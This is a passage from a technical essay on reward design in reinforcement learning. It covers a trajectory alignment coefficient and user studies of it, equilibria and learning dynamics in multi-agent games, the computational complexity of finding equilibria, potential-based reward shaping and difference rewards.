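Here $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

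In the paper's driving example, success earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. Most people would rather park. The four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches people's on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The mismatched pair determines whether the car takes dangerous trips, but the coefficient counts all pairs equally and so doesn't reflect how serious the mistake is.

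Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes neither the coefficient nor the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state (or the same distribution of starting states).

To test whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the objective. All participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but was computed from the time the agent spent fed. When they saw only the reward functions and this ranking, they chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the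 coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

In 11 of the 12 pairs listed in the appendix, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than 2 of the 200 steps on average, and those trained on the better reward for about 30 to 52. In each of those 11 pairs, only the worse reward was positive for being hungry but not thirsty. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people recognise a reward that fails completely, but provides less evidence about whether it helps them choose between two decent ones. That help is still useful, because practitioners without the coefficient missed many of these obvious failures.

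### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers played the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant watched 15 of those pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, five participants saw only the return of each trajectory, while the other six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights with five seeds and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

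Agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average when their designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when the designer had not. Designers who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower, but they changed the weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50 in the other group. The difference in landings is statistically significant, but it is fragile because there were so few designers. In the group without the coefficient, four designers' agents never landed on the pad, and the fifth's landed 99 per cent of the time.

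The individual results, which the paper's appendix lists, show how well the coefficient predicts success:

| Coefficient of final weights | Participant saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
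| 0.24 | no | 0% |

All three reward functions with a coefficient below 0.5 failed. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the results range from no landings at all to a perfect record, so in that range the coefficient says little. At 0.62, roughly one pair in five was in the wrong order, and the agents still landed every time. Presumably the mistakes concerned trajectories that didn't affect the best policy, such as two different ways of crashing. (The expert had ranked those too, and preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel first.)

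Another limit is that the coefficient compares a reward with someone's preferences and does not measure how easy the reward is to learn from. The participant whose weights had a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This is close to the objective and agrees fairly well with the expert's judgments, but a craft that rarely lands by chance has little to learn from. The low success rate may therefore reflect difficult learning more than a bad description of the goal.

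It is also unclear how many comparisons a designer needs. In the food-and-water grid, Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficients of 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and compared them with the coefficients from a set of 1,200. The average correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for sets of 25. But even 12 ranked trajectories contain 66 pairs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient in a racing game, where it predicted which trained agents the evaluator would prefer, but its predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. According to the paper, nobody has proved that a reward with a higher coefficient produces agents that people like better.

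### Trajectories that nobody listed

A reward function that ranks even one pair of trajectories in the wrong order does not match its designer's preferences. But even if it ranks every compared pair correctly, it may still be unsafe to train on, because training may produce a trajectory that was not in the comparison.

For example, the designer of the first reward in the grid study could have compared two trajectories with the food nine steps from the water. In one, the agent goes back and forth between water and food, and in the other it wanders around hungry and thirsty. On the simplified figures, the first earns 0.13 per step and the second earns −1. That is the right order, so the coefficient is 1. Adding a third trajectory, in which the agent stays at the water and earns 0.3 per step, would lower the coefficient to 0 without any change to the reward. This is because the reward ranks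 the third trajectory first, although the agent spends no more time fed than when it wanders.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories that differ in kind, and took theirs from partly trained agents. This makes the comparison more demanding but requires some training first. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by comparing "imagined" trajectories. When the reward is a weighted sum, the return depends only on the total of each term, so an imagined trajectory can be just a list of totals. For a policy on pandemic restrictions, the list could combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown. The method draws the totals at random from ranges that a language model estimates to be likely, and a person or another language model then picks the better of two lists.

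Random totals can include combinations that no designer would have thought of. But many of them may be physically impossible, and the lists don't show which of the others an agent could achieve. A designer can prefer 10 deliveries and no near-collisions to 8 deliveries and 1 near-collision without knowing whether any robot in that warehouse can achieve the first combination. Value iteration does account for what an agent can achieve, but only in small problems with known rules. With several robots, a trajectory also has to include what the others do, so there are many more possibilities for a designer to overlook.

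## What changes when several agents learn together

For one agent, the weights, the discount factor and the environment determine which policies are optimal. For several agents, the other agents' policies matter too. Suppose two robots now learn in the warehouse. Each can work fast or carefully, and each earns its own deliveries minus 0.6 times its own near-collisions. A fast partner causes more near-collisions:

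| Robot's policy | Expected return with a careful partner | Expected return with a fast partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7.6 (10 deliveries, 4 near-collisions) | 5.8 (10 deliveries, 7 near-collisions) |
| Careful | 7.4 (8 deliveries, 1 near-collision) | 6.2 (8 deliveries, 3 near-collisions) |

A robot gets more reward by working fast when its partner is careful and by working carefully when its partner is fast, so its optimal policy can be determined only once its partner's policy is fixed.

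With the others' policies fixed, robot $i$'s expected return is still a dot product of weights and totals,

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) uses this geometry of weighted sums to analyse each player's options against fixed opponents. But the totals now depend on everyone's policies, and the thresholds move with them. Working fast pays up to a weight of 2/3 with a careful partner and only up to 1/2 with a fast one.

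The usual replacement for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy $\pi^*$ that satisfies

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. The two robots have two equilibria without randomness, in which one works fast and the other carefully. (In a third, each works fast in a random third of its shifts.) The condition covers only changes that one agent makes alone, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

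### One shared reward, several equilibria

If all agents receive the same reward, they have no conflict of interest, and there is a best joint policy. Poor equilibria can still exist beside it. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, study a "penalty game" that one can picture as two robots meeting head-on in an aisle. Each robot takes the north side, stops, or takes the south side, and both receive the number in the table:

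| First robot | Second takes north | Second stops | Second takes south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes north | k | 0 | 10 |
| Stops | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes south | 10 | 0 | k |

Here $k$, the penalty for a collision, is zero or negative. The game has three equilibria in which neither robot randomises its choice. In two of them, the robots pass on different sides and earn 10. In the third, both stop and earn 2. A robot that starts moving while its partner stands still gets 0.

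None of these three outcomes includes a collision, so changing $k$ leaves the best joint policy and its value the same, but it does affect learning. At the start of training the partner acts more or less at random, so taking either side earns $(k+10)/3$ on average and stopping earns 2/3. Moving looks better only if $k$ is above −8. At $k=-100$ moving averages −30, and the robots soon learn to stop. Claus and Boutilier trained pairs of Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth, and found that a heavier penalty made the pairs less likely to reach the good equilibria.

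Newer algorithms have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* repeats the game for 25 rounds per episode, so 250 is the best possible score. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), all four methods tested scored 250 with no penalty. With a penalty of 25 or more, the optimistic method still scored 250, but the other three scored 50, or 2 points per round.

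The single robot with a near-collision penalty of 9 also stood still, but standing still was optimal for it. Here the robots stop although passing would earn them five times as much reward. Someone who watched both systems would see the same behaviour and might correct the weights in both, although only the single robot's reward favours standing still.

Learners can also improve at every step and still miss the best outcome. In Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game", both agents again receive the same number:

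| First agent | Second chooses X | Second chooses Y | Second chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses X | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Chooses Y | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Chooses Z | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents start with Z because it has the highest average reward against a random partner, and they earn 5. The second agent then finds that Y earns 6, and the first agent responds with Y, which earns 7. They stay there because reaching 11 would require both to switch to X at the same moment, and an agent that switches alone lowers the reward for both by 37 points. *QSIM* (2026) still uses this game as a test and notes that many algorithms fail to settle on the best outcome.

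One remedy is to make the learners optimistic, so they rate an action by what it earns if the partner makes the matching choice. Pure optimism did poorly in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, because north and south looked equally good and the agents could not settle who would take which. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to make the matching choice, they reached a good equilibrium every time, although Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary.

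### Adding a weight on the other agent's payoff

If agents have separate rewards, a designer can try to reduce conflict by adding a weighted share of each agent's payoff to the other's reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this weight can do. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

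Now let each agent receive its own payoff plus $w$ times the other's. The first agent's reward becomes:

| First agent | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is the better choice when $3 + 3w > 5$, or $w > 2/3$. Against a defector, it is better when $5w > 1 + w$, or $w > 1/4$. The game is symmetric, so the same thresholds hold for the second agent:

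| Weight on the other's payoff | Equilibria without randomness | Original payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One defects, the other cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

A moderate weight on others' welfare can therefore lead to one-sided exploitation. When $w$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, one agent's payoff drops from 1 to 0 and the other's rises from 1 to 5. The exploited agent has no reason to change, because at $w = 0.3$ it gets a reward of 1.5 for cooperating with a defector and would get only 1.3 for defecting. A designer who tracks only the total payoff would see an improvement at each threshold and might stop at 0.3.

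Other payoffs give a different middle range. Suppose a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and mutual defection gives each agent 2 instead of 1. An agent then does better by cooperating with a cooperator when $w > 1/3$, but does better by cooperating with a defector only when $w > 1$. Between these two values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and neither agent exploits the other.

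The jumps also depend on the agents having only two actions. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, analyse a version in which each agent chooses a degree of cooperation $x$ between 0 and 1. The first agent's loss is $x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2$, which rises with its own cooperation and falls with the other's. If each agent adds $w$ times the other's loss to its own, both choose $x = w/(1+w)$, so cooperation rises gradually from 0 at $w = 0$ to 1/2 at $w = 1$. A weight of 0.5 on the other agent can therefore lead to partial cooperation by both agents in one game and exploitation in another.

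### Sensible rewards that make everyone worse off

Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma hurts the other agent in an obvious way. In Braess's paradox, which Kwon and colleagues use as a test case, four drivers each want only to get from S to E quickly. One route goes through A and the other through B. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it. The roads from S to B and from A to E are wide and always take 45 minutes.

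Two drivers take each route, and every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched would be the third car on the other narrow road and need 75 minutes. The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all four cars on it, and a wide one always takes 45, so the route over both narrow roads is now the fastest whatever the others do. All four drivers take it and need 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. If one driver went back to an old route, that trip would take 85 minutes.

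Each driver's reward has one term, travel time, which measures exactly what that driver wants, so no weight needs correcting. The reward would also pass the hand checks from the previous section, because it correctly ranks a 65-minute trip above an 80-minute one. The problem arises only when all four drivers respond to one another.

A shared reward would help here. If every driver minimised the total time, one driver would take the 85-minute route, because the other three trips would shorten to 70 minutes and the total would fall from 320 to 295. Kwon and colleagues object that people really do want to shorten their own trip and not the city's average, so a shared reward would replace the drivers' objective with someone else's. (Shared team rewards also have practical drawbacks, which show up in training experiments.)

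### Learning while the others learn

Training may not reach an equilibrium. Each agent's problem keeps changing as the others learn, and this *non-stationarity* undermines the guarantees of single-agent algorithms. For example, a single Q-learning agent converges to the true action values if it tries every action often enough and reduces its learning rate suitably. Claus and Boutilier point out that this guarantee no longer holds when another agent is learning at the same time, unless that agent's policy eventually settles.

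Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, warn that a reward function that produces cooperation at iteration 1,000 may produce defection at iteration 2,000. Their example is hypothetical, but Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, observed something similar in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. Two agents first learned to hunt, and sometimes hunted together. Then one happened to eat the other and earned a large bonus, after which the policies became aggressive. The agents ended up keeping apart and hunting alone, although the reward weights had stayed the same throughout.

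The outcome of training can depend on the agents' starting policies. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma at $w = 0.5$, suppose the two agents cooperate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and learn by gradient ascent, each moving its probability in the direction that raises its own reward. Then $p_1$ changes at a rate of $1 - 1.5p_2$ and $p_2$ at a rate of $1 - 1.5p_1$. The gap between them changes at a rate of $1.5(p_1 - p_2)$, so any initial difference grows. If the agents start at 0.51 and 0.50, the first ends up always cooperating and the second always defecting. Two runs with the same reward function but different seeds could end with the roles reversed.

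Training may also never settle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which one agent chooses a number $x$ and receives $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and receives $-xy$. The only equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. Under simultaneous gradient ascent, the pair always moves at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so it circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards. Starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows from 1.41 to about 3.8 in 200 steps. Smaller steps only slow the drift. The pair does approach the equilibrium if each agent takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original point. With the same rewards, the distance then falls to about 0.5 in 200 steps.

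Reweighting the rewards doesn't stop this kind of cycling if the total has to stay the same. Kwon and colleagues prove that no way of redistributing the same total between the two agents makes the updates move towards the equilibrium. Because the two rewards add up to zero, every such redistribution gives another game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss.

In some games where the agents' policies cycle, the average policy performs well although the current one doesn't. Garrido-Merchán simulates rock-paper-scissors with multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards the actions that have earned most so far. After 2,000 steps, one agent's probability of playing rock had moved from 0.40 to 0.14, further from the equilibrium value of one third. The average over the whole run still converges to the equilibrium. If a designer deploys the last saved policy, an opponent can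 easily exploit it.

Algorithms that take the other agents into account do better, though not always. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports experiments by Hu and Wellman with Nash-Q, a method that computes an equilibrium at each state instead of treating the other agents as part of the environment. In a grid game with a unique equilibrium, Nash-Q converged in every trial, while independent Q-learning converged in 20 per cent. In a game with three equilibria, Nash-Q converged in 68 to 90 per cent of trials. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when there are several equilibria, small estimation errors can change which one Nash-Q chooses. Many results for other methods are local, meaning that they guarantee convergence only if training starts close enough to a stable equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in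 Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) notes that such results don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

The learning rule alone can determine which equilibrium the agents settle near. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse agents that test their beliefs about the others and explore less when their own expected return is high, so the agent with the lowest return is the most likely to disturb the current arrangement. In the long run, the agents spend nearly all their time near equilibria that make the lowest return as high as possible. A rule that linked exploration to return differently would favour other agents.

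Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, where each firm's reward is only its own profit. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, suitable learning settings make every long-run outcome collusive, with each firm earning more than at the standard competitive equilibrium. The theorem covers one family of learning rules, so it does not show that commercial pricing programs collude.

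### Equilibria that ordinary training misses

Tang and colleagues show that agents can fail to cooperate even when their reward doesn't discourage cooperation. Their first example is a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both go for a stag and 1 each if both go for a hare. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets $c$, which may be a large loss, and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

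Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability $q$. Hunting stag is the better choice if

$$4q + c(1-q) > 3q + (1-q)$$

With $c = -10$, this requires $q > 11/12$. If both agents start below 11/12, each learns to hunt stag less often, which makes stag hunting less attractive to the other. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, both are below 11/12 in $(11/12)^2$, or 84 per cent, of runs, so ordinary gradient training reaches the better equilibrium in at most 16 per cent of runs. With $c = -100$, it does so in at most 2 per cent. Tang and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, at four values of $c$ from −5 to −100. The agents rarely reached the better equilibrium, and they reached it less often as the loss grew.

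Continued exploration doesn't necessarily help. Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens in a milder stag hunt, where two agents who hunt stag together get a reward of 4 each, an agent who hunts hare always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. The agents revise their choices one at a time and usually, but not always, pick the better action. At one moderate level of randomness, they both hunt stag 12 per cent of the time and both hunt hare 85 per cent of the time. As the randomness decreases, the share of time they both hunt hare approaches 100 per cent. Hunting hare is safer if the partner makes a mistake, and exploration keeps producing mistakes.

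Tang and colleagues' remedy is *reward randomisation*. They train agents on many games with randomly altered payoffs, test the policies on the original game, and keep the best, which they can then train further on the original rewards. In some of the altered games, hunting stag is easy to learn. If each altered game draws its four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, $N$ runs find the better equilibrium with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, which is 99 per cent for ten runs. Ten ordinary runs at $c = -100$ would find it with probability at most 18 per cent.

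In larger games, Tang and colleagues randomised the reward weights. In Monster-Hunt, played on a 5 × 5 grid, an agent earns 5 for catching a monster together with its partner, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. They first trained policies with these three weights drawn at random between −5 and 5, then trained the best policies further on the original weights. This consistently produced a strategy in which the agents meet first and then approach the monster together. Six other methods earned clearly less, including one that trained just as many policies in parallel without altering the reward.

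The gap was largest in a version of Agar.io with no penalty for losing mass. Two standard approaches averaged rewards of 3.2 and 3.3 and never learned to cooperate, while reward randomisation averaged 8.9. The best policies from the first stage came from weights that gave no bonus for eating the other player. In the version with a penalty for lost mass, reward randomisation averaged 4.3 against 3.8 for the better baseline, and the standard approaches also sometimes learned to cooperate. Each experiment had only three seeds, and the researchers chose games in which cooperation is risky and hard to find. Still, they measured these results with the original rewards, so the better strategies were already available under the original weights.

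### Computing equilibria in advance

A designer who knows all the rules can try to compute the equilibria before training. This takes minutes by hand for a small payoff table, but for larger games it is much harder than solving the corresponding single-agent problem.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise, but finding one can be hard. For two players with arbitrary payoffs, the problem is PPAD-complete. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PPAD, roughly, as the class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason as Nash equilibria. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them, but nobody has proved it. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding an approximate equilibrium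 is still PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game, and a later result by Rubinstein makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely even for a small fixed error.

Equilibria are easier to find in some kinds of games. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If all players share one reward, the entry with the highest reward in the table is both an equilibrium and the best outcome.

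This shortcut fails once the agents act over time and see different things. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that share a reward but must each act on their own observations. For two or more agents and a fixed number of steps (smaller than the number of states), finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A single agent's problem is in P if the agent sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it doesn't. NEXP-complete problems are proven to have no fast algorithm, which is only conjectured for PPAD and PSPACE, and the best algorithms for them most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

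In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues use a huge grid that has to be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment shows each of two agents one position, each agent names a tile for it, and the agents lose a point if their answers could not belong to one valid tiling. Because neither agent knows which position the other has seen, they can avoid ever losing a point only by agreeing on a complete valid tiling beforehand. The difficulty arises because a task with a short description can require a joint policy that solves an enormous puzzle.

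As with one agent, these are worst-case results, and a particular team's problem may be much easier. Garrido-Merchán cites a result by Becker and colleagues for agents that fully observe their own surroundings, do not affect one another's movements or observations, and are linked only by a joint reward. Their problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but much easier than NEXP-complete. Anyone can also run a trained team's policies and measure what they do, so hardness does not make the team's behaviour unpredictable. It does rule out a fast algorithm that finds the best joint policy in every decentralised problem. If the conjecture about PPAD is true, it also rules out a training method that quickly finds an equilibrium in every game.

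Checking whether a joint policy is an equilibrium is often much easier than finding one. In a fully observed problem with a manageable number of states, the designer can fix every policy but one, compute that agent's best response with value iteration, and repeat for each agent. If no agent can improve on its current policy, the joint policy is an equilibrium. Two robots that have both stopped in the aisle would pass this test, because the test changes only one policy at a time.

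## Shaping rewards that preserve the optimum, and their limits in groups

Designers add reward terms to speed up learning or to steer a team towards a better equilibrium, but an added term can also make the wrong behaviour optimal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

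### A reward that cancels around a loop

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a few states. A still smaller version has three places, A, B and C, on a circular track. The agent can reach the goal only from C. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for any step that doesn't. The designer adds 3 points for each step from A to B and from B to C. A full lap then earns 6 points in bonuses and loses 3 for the steps, a net gain of 3. Without discounting, every extra lap raises the total, so the agent does best by never going to the goal.

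Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, one lap looks like this:

| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward | Same reward, discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|
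| A to B | 3 | 3γ − 0 | 3γ |
| B to C | 3 | 6γ − 3 | 6γ² − 3γ |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 6 | −6γ² |
| Whole lap | 6 | | 0 |

In the last column, each move cancels what the previous move added. The agent is still penalised for its three steps, so circling now loses points.

The same cancellation, called telescoping, happens on any route. If an episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the shaping rewards add up to

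$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the starting state $s_0$, which the agent cannot choose. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

The factor $\gamma$ in front of $\Phi(s')$ is easy to forget. Without it, a lap at a discount factor of 0.9 adds 3 + 2.7 − 4.86 = 0.84 points. The total then depends on the agent's route, and the shaping reward is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimum.

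### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Klassen notes that it also preserves near-optimal policies, since it shifts the value of every policy equally. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The potential can be any function of the state, including a misleading one, but the theorem has conditions:

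- The shaping term uses the same discount factor as the learner.
- The potential stays fixed during learning. (Later work relaxes this condition.)
- If there is no discounting, every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more.

Shaping can change which outcome is best when episodes end in states with different potentials. After $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which includes the potential of the final state. Suppose an undiscounted episode can end in one of two rooms, with original rewards of 10 and 8. If the rooms have potentials of 0 and 5 and the start has 0, the totals are 10 and 13, so the worse room becomes the better choice. Setting the potential to zero once the episode is over prevents this. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) do this in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for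 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by moving every agent to an absorbing state after the last step, which subtracts the potential of the final state.

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the problem. Other bonuses are harmless in many environments, but each changes the optimal policy in at least one.

A good potential approximates the best return obtainable from each state. If it matched that value exactly, the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead, but a designer who knew the value would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice the designer estimates it. Klassen describes a grid on which each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. A reasonable estimate there is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

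The weight on a potential-based term is easier to choose than most, because doubling it cannot change which policies are optimal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but were significantly more robust to changes in scale. For a designer who tunes weights by trial and error, that robustness could matter more than faster learning.

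### The same equilibria, but not always the same outcome

With several agents, the theorem applies to each agent's best responses. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, a potential-based term changes agent $i$'s return by $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whatever agent $i$ does, so its best responses stay the same. A Nash equilibrium consists of best responses, so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same too. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves this for any number of shaped agents.

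Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, used another method to prove that potential-based bonuses leave a game's equilibria unchanged. They also proved the converse, that any other kind of bonus changes the equilibria of at least one game. Their counterexample has three states. One agent can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second, and the other agents' actions have no effect. If the direct route originally earns 2 points and the detour earns nothing, the agent should go directly. But if a bonus that is not potential-based gives the detour 4 points more than the direct route, the detour comes out 2 points ahead.

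An unchanged set of equilibria does not mean an unchanged result of training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a Q-learner, potential-based shaping has the same effect as different starting values. Take one learner with shaping and another without it, and let the second start with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimate for every action in state $s$. After a step with reward $r$, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

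$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner's reward has no shaping terms, but its estimates for $s'$ and $s$ already include $\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$, so each experience changes both learners' estimates by the same amount. Given the same experiences, their estimates therefore always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses by comparing actions, such as usually picking the best one and sometimes a random one, gives both learners the same probability of choosing each action.

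For a single Q-learner that explores enough, starting values affect only how long learning takes. In a group, they also affect what each agent tries early on, and so what the other agents experience and learn. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping just one agent can lead the whole group to a different equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the outcome also depended on where the agents started.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learners in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one, where the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The risky branch is better only if the actions match more than 95 per cent of the time, but two untrained agents match about half the time. The game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises: the safe branch and the two ways of matching.

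The researchers ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching on the risky branch 72 per cent of the time. A good potential, which was high on the risky branch and higher after a match, raised this to 100 per cent. After 2,000 episodes, agents trained with this potential were more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became.

A badly chosen potential, which was highest after a mismatch, reduced matching to 0 per cent. The agents settled on the safe branch within about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents, so fast convergence did not indicate a good result. They never settled on mismatching, even though the potential favoured it, because mismatching is not an equilibrium of the original game.

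For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko tried ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch (plus 5 for the starting state, which every route includes). A mismatch then earns 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match earns 20 and the safe branch earns 9, and the agents learned to mismatch.

Devlin and Kudenko's proof covers which equilibria exist, but not whether agents learn to reach one. Agents whose policies cycle around an equilibrium without shaping may still do so with shaping.

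### Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

A potential requires some idea of which states are good. *Difference rewards* instead require a way to calculate how the team would have done without a given agent. If $G(z)$ is the team's reward in situation $z$, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation with agent $i$'s contribution removed, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Devlin and colleagues tested these rewards on a beach with five sections and 100 agents, each choosing a section for the day. A section with $x$ visitors scores $xe^{-x/7}$, which is highest at seven visitors, and the team's reward is the sum of the section scores. With 20 agents in each section, the total is 5.74. The best arrangement puts seven agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total of 10.30.

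Suppose each agent receives only its own section's score. With 20 agents in each section, an agent that moves to another section lowers its reward from 1.149 to 1.046, so everyone stays. Moving would help the team slightly, though, because the section the agent leaves gains 0.110 and the one it joins loses 0.103. The difference reward is −0.110 for staying and −0.103 for moving, so an agent that receives it does better by moving.

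The team reward favours the move by the same 0.007. But when 99 other agents also move and sometimes act at random, a learner can hardly detect such a small change in the team's total. The difference reward removes much of that noise. In the experiment, agents did worst with their own section's score, better with the team reward and best with the difference reward.

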